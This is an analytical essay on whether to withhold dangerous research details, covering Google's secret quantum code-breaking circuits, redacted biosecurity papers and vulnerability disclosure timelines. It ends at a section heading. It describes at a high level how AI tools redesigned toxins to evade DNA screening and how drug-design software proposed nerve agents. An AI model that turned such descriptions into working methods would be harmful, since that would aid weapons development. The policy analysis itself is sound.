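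Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims but did show that the proof was only as reliable as the program behind it. Someone could have used the same bugs to announce a fake breakthrough and frighten the cryptocurrency markets, something Google had chosen a proof partly to prevent. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its test program with clear instructions. In the same post, Ryan used older papers and the announced counts to work out the obstacle that Google's secret circuit probably had to overcome. The usual way of doing division reversibly adds about 512 qubits of bookkeeping, too many to fit under Google's totals.

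At the start of June, about two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher at the French institute Inria, published full circuit designs and code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher declined to argue at length with Google's reasons for secrecy and followed the field's older practice of making results fully reproducible.

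Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained why hiding the circuits was unlikely to work. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing, a little publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Gidney added that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it, and cited George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Finally, a ruthless government could still learn whom to coerce from a proof that hides the method. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

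The argument about coercion did not apply in 2026, because nobody yet had a machine worth coercing anyone for. The other two fit the search decision closely, and the public contest ECDSA.Fail gives some evidence on the first. Gidney attributes the contest directly to Google's paper. Participants and their AI agents competed to reduce the resources needed for point addition, measured as qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors by late July, when the best score was less than half of Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was an author of both papers.

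The contest fixed one of the two points in advance, which made the task somewhat easier than the one Google had solved. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning July circuit to the harder task, where it still beat Google's on both measures.

| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
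| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted July circuit | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

### The announcement or the earlier paper

Gidney admits that the team expected the secret to come out within the year, because it had already published the key idea. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, October 2025) describes a quantum algorithm for an optimisation problem unrelated to code-breaking. Four of its eight authors also worked on the March paper. The paper makes the algorithm more efficient by running Euclid's procedure for common divisors in much less memory, and the same procedure is the bottleneck in point addition. The abstract mentions that the improvements apply to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm, which breaks elliptic-curve keys.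 The abstract of Khattar's conference talk of the same title also mentions this.

In the contest, this idea seems to have mattered more than the number of people looking. According to Long and colleagues, the early entries kept an older method of division and packed it more carefully, which cut the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002. Participants then adopted the October paper's approach, which Schrottenloher had adapted to elliptic curves, and the count fell to 1,168. More attention had produced steady improvement, but the contestants got close to Google's figure only with the published idea. They might eventually have found it themselves, but they didn't need to once it was public.

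The case for blaming the announcement rests on timing. The October paper had been public for more than five months without anyone publishing circuits like Google's, but Schrottenloher published some within two months of the announcement. Schrottenloher credits the October paper with the main idea but takes the overall structure of the attack and the size of the lookup table, among other things, from the March paper, and designs the circuits to match the resource use of Google's. The announcement gave a specialist a reason to reread the October paper and a target to aim for.

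But Schrottenloher had already helped design another elliptic-curve attack before Google's announcement, one that used very few qubits and far more gates (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). A Chinese team also published its own space-saving method for the division step only days after the announcement, much too soon to have developed it in response. Researchers were already closing in on the problem. Most likely, the October paper made the secret impossible to keep for long, and the announcement determined when it came out. Without the announcement, open circuits might have taken several months longer, perhaps a year, and defenders would have spent that time without the warning.

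If Google had wanted to protect the circuits, it would have had to do so before October, by withholding a paper about optimisation because one of its parts could also help break codes. Gidney compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means keeping another. Quantum circuits share adders, multipliers and lookups, so a serious policy of secrecy about attacks would soon cover a good deal of harmless work. Considering only the paper in question therefore understates the harm of withholding it.

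### What two months bought

The delay prevented no attacks, since no quantum computer in 2026 could have run the circuits. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a machine able to break a 256-bit key will arrive between 2027 and 2033. Secrecy would have hindered that machine's owner only if the circuits had stayed secret until then and remained better than anything published. By July they were no longer the best. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a newer result from Initio Intelligence that cuts the full attack to about 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates on roughly 1,400 to 2,000 logical qubits, while Google's faster version needed up to 70 million gates on 1,450.

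It is also hard to see which attacker secrecy would have stopped. Anyone who builds a quantum computer with half a million physical qubits can presumably also hire people who understand quantum arithmetic. Babbush and colleagues worry about latecomers who catch up quickly through industrial espionage, and these latecomers might be better at stealing hardware designs than at designing algorithms. More efficient circuits would also help someone whose machine was slightly too small for the older methods. Both cases are possible, but they concern a time when far better circuits will probably be public.

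Defenders used the two months, though open publication would have given them the same time. Google was already working to replace its vulnerable cryptography by a new deadline of 2029. Within about a week of the announcement, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, cited Google's unpublished algorithm as a reason for urgency. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Cloudflare now also aims to finish by 2029. Both deadlines are earlier than those in the proposed US government standard, which would discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

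On the same day as Google's estimate, a company called Oratomic estimated that a different kind of quantum computer, built from neutral atoms, could break a similar elliptic-curve key with about 10,000 physical qubits. Cloudflare considered this the bigger breakthrough. Oratomic explained its general approach but, by Cloudflare's account, also left out crucial details on purpose. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward because of the two results, though it could not fully check either.

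Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* goes through the evidence in more detail. Days after the announcement, the consultancy advised all its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. It argued that moving too early wastes money on longer keys and extra engineering, while moving too late lets attackers forge signatures and read messages they recorded years before. Clients therefore need not be sure of Google's numbers to follow the advice. Symbolic Software nevertheless disliked having to give it on those terms, because readers could check the claim Google had chosen to prove but could not look for errors in the surrounding argument or see whether the design could be improved. It feared that less careful groups would use the same method, and it asked for other teams to reproduce the estimates.

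Schrottenloher's paper did just that. Ivezic, a consultant who also sells advice on the transition, argues that security planners could rely on the numbers only once the circuits were open. That is too strong, given how quickly Cloudflare and Symbolic Software moved. Most defenders need to know that they must switch to new cryptography and roughly by when, and the replacement is the same whatever circuit the attacker uses. Even interim measures depend more on how much computation the attack takes than on the circuit's design. Babbush and colleagues estimate from the gate counts that an attacker could do half the computation in advance and then find a Bitcoin user's key in 9 to 12 minutes. The network takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might take the money first, and a wallet developer can act on that risk without seeing the circuit.

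Open circuits gave planners a better idea of how the resources the attack would need were changing. In March, Google's proof set an upper limit on those resources, but nobody outside the team could tell how much waste was left in the design. Within four months of the announcement, the contest had shown that there was a lot. Defenders who treated the March figures as stable would have been too optimistic. Trail of Bits makes the related point that a proof can persuade people to patch but cannot ultimately replace publishing the details, because others improve on work they can read.

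### Redacted evidence and a named weakness

Anthropic faced a similar choice with evidence that no program could check. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

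The worry is reasonable when applied to the search decision. Rivals already knew that AI could help with AI research, so the overall estimate probably changed their odds very little. Details about which uses of AI had worked would show them where to direct their effort, which is more like Bostrom's data hazard. But the redactions also protected a commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much was deleted for each reason.

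Google could replace trust in its team with a proof because a computer can check the statement "this circuit passes these tests." It can't check "AI has doubled the pace of our research," so readers of METR's assessment have to rely on an outside group that saw the evidence, and on its willingness to disagree with the company. METR has shown some, having also judged that Anthropic's own risk report from August understated the acceleration. This is a weaker guarantee of the narrow fact at issue than a zero-knowledge proof, but an evaluator can examine the surrounding argument, which Symbolic Software found missing in Google's case.

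In the same month, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA, another widely used form of public-key cryptography, when it uses 1,024-bit keys. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys in bulk. AI agents guided by human experts found both within weeks, according to a November 2026 report on Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*.

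A rival who knows only the bare claim still learns that there are two weaknesses, roughly where they lie, and that a search by AI agents took only weeks. In the example of the rival team, the last fact lowers the cost of the search as well as raising the odds of success. If the cost falls from 10 to 2, the break-even odds fall from 20% to 4%, and the rival may start looking for other weaknesses that nobody has announced. Defenders can also act on the claim alone. For more than a decade they have had good reason to abandon 1,024-bit keys, and longer keys are readily available. The bare claim is therefore more useful to them than Google's estimate was for Bitcoin, where even people who believed it had no quick way to change the cryptography.

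## Publishing biological and chemical results without the method

Biologists and chemists can seldom prove a claim while keeping the method secret, the way Google did with its quantum circuits. Their colleagues believe a result about a virus or a toxin because the paper explains how to repeat the experiment, and an attacker would need much the same explanation. Since 2001, journals have tried several ways around this problem, including redaction.

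### How redaction works

The first step is to decide which details to remove, such as the laboratory procedure, the list of genetic changes, and any sequence or dataset that would let a reader skip the experiment. The general finding usually stays in. The next step is to check whether a specialist could fill the gaps from the remaining text and older papers. If the procedure was standard, deleting it achieves little.

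Vaccine developers and health officials may need the deleted details, so somebody has to keep the full version and decide who can have it. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants to discuss two papers on bird flu that existed in full and redacted versions. Their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists what would have to be settled before sharing the details this way: the criteria for access, the organisation in charge, a secure way of sending the details, and whether the recipients could keep them confidential.

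Other scientists must also be able to check the result. Referees can read the full version before publication, but they are few and rarely repeat the work. Authors can leave the full version with a third party and publish a hash commitment to it, but the hash does not show that the experiment worked. An outside laboratory needs the details to test that, and it must be free to publish findings that disagree. The rules on access affect how reliable the result is, as well as how safe it is to publish.

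The main cases appear below, roughly in order of how long the information stayed closed.

| Result | What stayed closed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Modified mousepox virus (2001) | Nothing | |
| 1918 influenza virus (2005) | Nothing | |
| Attack on the milk supply (2005) | The whole paper | About a month past its planned date |
| Bird flu that spreads between ferrets (2011–12) | Both papers | About half a year |
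| New botulinum toxin (2013) | The genetic sequence | Over a year |
| Toxic molecules from drug-design software (2022) | The molecules | Indefinitely |
| AI-redesigned proteins (2025) | Sequences and other sensitive data | Indefinitely, except to approved applicants |

### Two viruses published in full

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people worried that the same modification might let smallpox escape its vaccine. The *Journal of Virology* nevertheless published the paper with its method. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

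This argument concerns accidents. Scientists can't avoid a dangerous modification unless they know which one it is, so a paper has to identify the modification but doesn't have to include the full protocol. Other laboratories did take up the work. In 2003 a team at Saint Louis University announced that it had made an even deadlier mousepox virus to test drugs and vaccines. Nobody is known to have tried the modification on smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep smallpox virus, so getting the virus was probably a bigger obstacle for a would-be attacker than learning the method. The published method will still be available if the virus ever becomes easier to get.

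In October 2005 *Science* and *Nature* published papers on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million people. One team had rebuilt the virus and another had finished sequencing its genome. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new committee of experts advising the US government, had reviewed both papers that September. According to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board concluded that they should be published openly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times* that the genome was a recipe for destruction.

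Researchers have since used the 1918 sequence to compare the virus with later strains. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, they found that the swine flu vaccine also protected mice against the 1918 virus. Many people now have some immunity to a relative of the 1918 virus, so having the 1918 genome in a public database is probably less dangerous than it was in 2005, a change the board could not have foreseen.

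Full publication was the normal outcome at the time, even for papers that journals checked for security risks. In a 2005 talk, *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, *Nature* editor Campbell reported that the American Society for Microbiology had reviewed more than 500 manuscripts on tightly controlled microbes and toxins and withheld none. He said the *Nature* journals had sent several papers out for security assessment without changing any decision. According to Campbell, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) had handled more than 100 papers on the most dangerous class of agents and, until it received a paper about milk, had never rejected, delayed or modified one for security reasons.

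### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply using botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, and estimated that a single attack could poison more than half a million people. *PNAS* planned to publish their paper in late May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, wrote to Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, calling the paper a "roadmap for terrorists" and asking the academy not to publish it. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that *PNAS* published it on 28 June, after several weeks of talks, with no substantive changes.

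Alberts argued in an accompanying editorial that anyone could find the data through an internet search, that open criticism would make the analysis more reliable, and that showing the results only to a small circle of officials would keep them from many people who could use them. Wein added that the public could press policymakers who were slow to act. A spokesman for the health department replied that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with any consequences, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005).

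Redaction would have helped little here. The paper was a calculation from public information, so its main risk was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, that of drawing attackers' attention to the milk supply. Deleting the numbers would not have removed that risk, and it would have given regulators less reason to act. Alberts's point about the internet does not fully answer the objection, since gathering scattered facts into one analysis saves an attacker work.

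There has been no known attack of this kind. The paper's effect on defences is unclear, because dairies had begun changing how they pasteurise milk after the attacks of September 2001. Wein acknowledged that the original estimate of deaths might therefore be too high (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). The paper recommended requiring tests for the toxin and making voluntary safety guidelines mandatory. Wein put the cost of removing the threat at about one cent per half-gallon of milk. The federal government was already trying to get every dairy to follow the new pasteurisation process, and Alberts hoped publicity would help.

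### Bird flu: the redaction that nobody could run

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between mammals. Then two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

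The US government asked the NSABB for advice. In October 2011 eight of its members received the manuscripts by courier, with orders to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members and about two dozen advisers soon joined, and the review took five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions but not the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It called this step unprecedented in the life sciences. Its members wrote that showing such a pandemic was possible had value by itself, because governments had been unsure and could now prepare.

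The board could only advise. The editors of both journals said they would consider redaction if the government found a way to give the details to researchers who needed them. In December officials said they were working on a secure system, but it never appeared. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this research for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted about a year.

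One obstacle was export control. Governments restrict the export of knowledge that could help to make weapons. They normally exempt basic research, but only if scientists share it openly, so a scientist who agrees to limit access loses the exemption. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly accepted the board's advice, and that while their papers were on hold, US and Dutch export controls stopped them from sharing details freely with colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March, officials needed special licences from both governments before foreign experts could read the new manuscripts, and the experts had to read them on paper and hand them back.

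Under a 1985 presidential directive, American policy also had no category between open and classified for fundamental research. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classifying the bird flu work was impractical because the teams had done it in unclassified laboratories. That left export control law as the only legal basis for redaction, but the same law stopped scientists from sharing the details selectively.

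The WHO's participants also saw no practical way to send the details to everyone who needed them, including laboratories monitoring bird flu in the countries where it circulates, and keep the information secret. Some thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the deleted parts, since neither team had used new methods. The participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the findings. They preferred full disclosure, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety.

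Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and that "no agency was willing to take it on."

### The second vote

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board considered them again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

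The majority thought the data would not help anyone do harm in the near term. One of the researchers had explained that the modified virus could spread through the air between ferrets but did not kill those that caught it that way. The majority also thought that laboratories monitoring wild birds might use the list of mutations to recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding it might damage cooperation with the countries that supplied virus samples. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would help attackers immediately. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

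Both sides said there was a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive results. The majority also said that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

It is unclear how much the board changed its mind because of the new evidence and how much because it had no alternative. Michael Imperiale, another member, told GBH that the board had learned that sharing with only some people would be impossible, which left full publication or none. Some members of the majority might well have voted for controlled access if it had existed. Michael Osterholm, who objected to the reversal, complained that the meeting had included nobody from the front line of flu monitoring and that the classified briefing was useless, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles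 U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

The US government accepted the advice in April. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the findings were clearly valuable in preparing for a pandemic and had to reach the people who could use them. The Dutch government still would not let Fouchier send the revised paper to *Science*, because once the journal had it, the US Constitution would protect the journal's right to publish it. The Dutch government gave permission at the end of the month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

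The same issue of *Science* carried a follow-up study that used the two lists of mutations to judge how close wild bird flu viruses were to spreading between mammals. When H5N1 spread through American dairy cattle in 2024, health officials checked the virus for changes linked to adaptation to mammals, which scientists know about partly from experiments of this kind. This supports the majority's claim about monitoring. The minority's worry about speed also looks reasonable, since the virus had been in cattle for months before anyone identified it.

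### A toxin without its sequence

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism. They thought that none of the existing antitoxins worked well against it. The scientists and the journal published the discovery without the genetic sequence, which they also kept out of public databases. They planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin was ready, and apparently decided to withhold it without a formal government review.

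Redaction was simpler here than for bird flu because the sequence was clearly separate from the rest of the paper and the authors had a definite condition for releasing it. Doctors could watch for cases without the sequence. Antitoxin developers needed more than the paper contained, but there were few of them.

The condition was based on a mistake. In late 2014, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the bacterium, which let others see that the toxin was a hybrid of known types. In 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an antitoxin already in use neutralised it. Other laboratories could not check how new or how dangerous the toxin was until they had the strain and its sequence, so withholding them made it harder to discover that secrecy was less necessary than it had seemed.

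The authors may still have been right to withhold the sequence, given what they believed. But this suggests that anyone who withholds a result because they believe no defence exists should immediately give the full details to at least one independent laboratory and ask it to test that belief.

### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical misuse of drug-design software. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, designed medicines with software that normally avoided toxic molecules. A Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological protection invited the company to talk about how people might misuse such technology. The company's researchers, who had never considered the question, set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six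 hours it proposed 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Their paper states the claim and outlines the method but does not list the new molecules. They say that they can erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, and that similar software and toxicity data were publicly available. Withholding the list therefore protected against people who could not run such software themselves, few of whom could make a nerve agent.

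This is the clearest case in the group of a demonstration whose only benefit is a warning. The software has a beneficial use, but the list of poisons has none, and the authors named none for it. By contrast, the mousepox team was trying to find a way to control mice, and the bird flu teams wanted to know which mutations to watch for.

The paper proved fairly little. Its toxicity figures are predictions, and turning a designed molecule into a weapon takes chemists, equipment and ingredients that governments control. Anyone who had all of these could make a nerve agent that has been known for decades, so a new one would add little, except perhaps for evading detection or controls. This limits both the harm from publishing and the value of the warning. The paper was most useful to other companies like the authors' own, which had the software and had never considered its misuse.

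The authors proposed remedies, including access to models through a controlled interface, a hotline for reporting misuse, and ethics training for scientists. The paper became a standard example in policy documents about AI and weapons, but it is hard to name a defence that exists because of it.

### Data on application

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders against known dangerous sequences. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software often failed to recognise them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they took their approach from computer security and delayed disclosure until a repair was in place. They worked privately for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Their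 paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the repairs.

The team tested screening software from four developers, working only on computers and making none of the toxins. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025) reports that the software at first let hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences through and that each repaired version missed only a few percent. According to the *Science* paper, the weakest tool flagged about 23% of the redesigned sequences before the repairs. Afterward, the four tools flagged on average about 72% of all the sequences and 97% of those that computer models rated most likely to work as the original toxin does. The 97% matters more because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is harmless, but that figure depends on the models' ratings being right.

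The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other people could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The paper describes the problem and the repairs, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code.

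A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving any material, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose it. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and to pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

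This arrangement is close to what the NSABB wanted in 2012, and it worked partly because the problem was easier. The withheld material was a set of files, and the developers of screening software, who needed it most urgently, had been working on the project before it was public. By contrast, the laboratories that needed the bird flu data were spread around the world, and many had no part in the research. IBBIS was also willing to take on the work, and the work was funded.

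Under this system, an approved scientist who finds an error may be unable to publish the evidence without breaking the agreement. Outsiders also need to know how many people apply and how many the committee rejects, because approving nobody amounts to secrecy and approving everyone offers little protection. It is unclear how well a committee can judge a stranger's purpose from an application form. An employer's name and a record of published research are reasonable evidence, but they favour established institutions in rich countries.

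Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the same arrangement again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), which tested whether the repaired software still recognised redesigned sequences when given only short pieces of them. Two of the four tools did so reliably unchanged, and updated versions of the other two improved. The paper, published in July, gives the overall results openly, but the supplementary data are available only through IBBIS.

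The authors conclude that the repaired software works against the AI design tools now widely used. They cite a separate laboratory study on harmless proteins, which found that those tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the repaired screening. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve, and they want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known ones. The repair may therefore not last, and because the data will be safe to release only after a lasting repair, declassification may take a long time.

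### What the outcomes can show

Four of these cases ended in full publication: mousepox, the 1918 virus, the milk model and bird flu. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the published results to cause harm. Four cases are too few to show whether the people who objected were wrong.

If each publication had a 20% chance of leading to a misuse that somebody noticed, the chance of seeing none in four would still be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 1% each, it would be 96%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 99.96%. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but four cases are too few to tell 1% from one in 10,000. That difference matters for a virus that could start a pandemic. If a pandemic killed ten million people, a 1% chance of causing it would mean an expected 100,000 deaths, while one in 10,000 would mean 1,000.

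Misuse may also go unnoticed. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for about 20 years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and other governments learned how large it was only after some of its scientists defected. A laboratory that secretly copied a published experiment would leave no trace in the literature, and an outbreak that began there might look natural.

There is even less evidence that secrecy prevents harm. The bird flu redaction never took effect. The botulinum sequence was withheld for a little over a year, and nobody is known to have misused the toxin either during that time or since the sequence was released.

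Benefits are easier to trace, because scientists cite the papers they use and companies announce repairs. The clearest change in defences is the repair of the DNA-screening software, since the team measured detection before and after. The dairy industry's changes are much weaker evidence, because they began before the paper. The bird flu and 1918 papers led to much research that other scientists could not have done as easily from redacted versions. It is less certain that follow-up research has saved anyone, and some of it, like the work on the second mousepox virus, produced dangerous results of its own.

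After the bird flu dispute, the NSABB listed four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1: the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, good countermeasures are lacking, and misuse would take little further information and only accessible skills and materials. The board added that a single feature may be decisive and that people will disagree in applying them. The later cases suggest another difficulty: an assessment of countermeasures can be wrong or become outdated. The 2009 pandemic gave many people some protection against the 1918 virus, and an antitoxin for the new botulinum toxin had existed all along.

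Restrictions therefore need a review date as well as a reason. The botulinum researchers had a condition for release and the IBBIS system provides for declassification, but the bird flu recommendation had neither. A fixed date would also require the people holding the data to check whether defenders have used the delay.

In the protein case, most defenders had repaired their screening software before the paper came out, because the software's developers had received the details in confidence. Printing the sequences in *Science* would have given those developers nothing new. The published claim was still useful to DNA companies and governments outside the project, which could now ask whether the software they relied on had been repaired.

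## Publishing exploits after time for repair

The team that tested the DNA-screening software borrowed its schedule from computer security, where researchers routinely publish dangerous results after a delay. Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for making the details public. The maker releases a patch. The finder waits a few more weeks while users install it, then publishes the details, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. If there is no patch by the set date, the finder usually publishes anyway.

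Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's use of AI to find software flaws, describes the industry's convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes first. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and software makers, publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products from any company, allows 90 days, and its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019) also explains why the team thinks deadlines are necessary. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for reports sent from January 2027.

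| Finder | Time for a patch | Wait between patch and details |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None; publishes on day 45 |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 14 if a patch is about to ship | 30 days |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero and Anthropic both allow about a week.

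### Why finders set a date

In the year before October 2001, computer worms, programs that spread by themselves, did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed security researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that each of the five worms named in the essay used a flaw for which somebody had published such instructions, and that some worms reused the published code down to the file names. Culp thought the instructions were no use to administrators, who need a patch and don't need to know how the flaw works, "any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache" to take an aspirin.

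The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was the best-known opponent of this view. Schneier (2001) replied a month later that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict information about flaws. In a 2007 essay, he described how researchers had come to publish everything. They first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. They then announced flaws without giving details, and companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies started making repairs only when researchers published complete details. Schneier argued that a flaw costs users much more than it costs the company that made it, so the company repairs it when the bad publicity becomes expensive. On this account, private reporting with a deadline works because researchers can threaten full publication.

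Culp and Schneier were mostly talking about different people. Schneier's evidence is that software makers wrote patches faster under pressure. Culp's best evidence is that few users had installed the patches for the flaws the worms exploited, though makers had released them as much as a year in advance. Publishing an exploit can shame a company into writing a patch, but it does much less to get millions of people to install it.

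CERT/CC (2000) had already announced a policy, effective 9 October of that year, that set the 45-day limit but did not cover exploits. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC said that few people benefit from published exploits compared with the number harmed by their misuse. It would publish the claim and enough of the method for people to protect themselves, but not the exploits themselves.

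For more than ten years before they founded Project Zero, Google's researchers let each maker decide when to publish. Many repairs took over six months and some never came. Project Zero also argues that delay is dangerous because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers, though nobody knows how often. It has allowed more time than its policy permits in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

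### Announcing a report before the repair

A patch often passes through several companies before it reaches anyone's device. When the maker of a graphics chip repairs its driver, for example, phone companies still have to put the new driver into their own updates. Project Zero calls the delay between these steps the "upstream patch gap", and on 29 July 2025 it began a trial meant to shorten the gap. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the name of the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, so that companies further down the chain would know to ask for a patch. The team would withhold all technical details until the usual time.

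Willis denied that this would help attackers, calling it "an alert, not a blueprint". That is probably right for a single flaw, since everyone assumes that large programs have flaws, but a list can reveal more. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, where the team posts these announcements, listed more than 40 reports still within their deadlines, and 30 of them concerned one company's image-handling software. Someone deciding where to search for flaws would learn that a skilled team had found many there. As with Google's quantum circuits, the claim alone makes a search more likely to succeed.

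The same list has details of 57 reports from 2026 that makers have closed. The median repair took 42 days, and 54 repairs took 90 days or less. For 46 of the reports, the list gives the date on which the first user's device received protection as "Unknown". After 15 months, the trial has therefore produced a useful record of how fast makers respond, but hardly any evidence on the upstream gap, which it was meant to shorten.

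In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) welcomed the extra pressure on makers but worried that an alert that doesn't say how serious a flaw is could cause needless alarm. He also noted that Google is not a neutral party when it publicises flaws in its competitors' products. The record partly eases that last concern, since five of the six reports that had passed their deadlines without a repair by November were about Google's own Pixel phones or Android.

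### Firesheep

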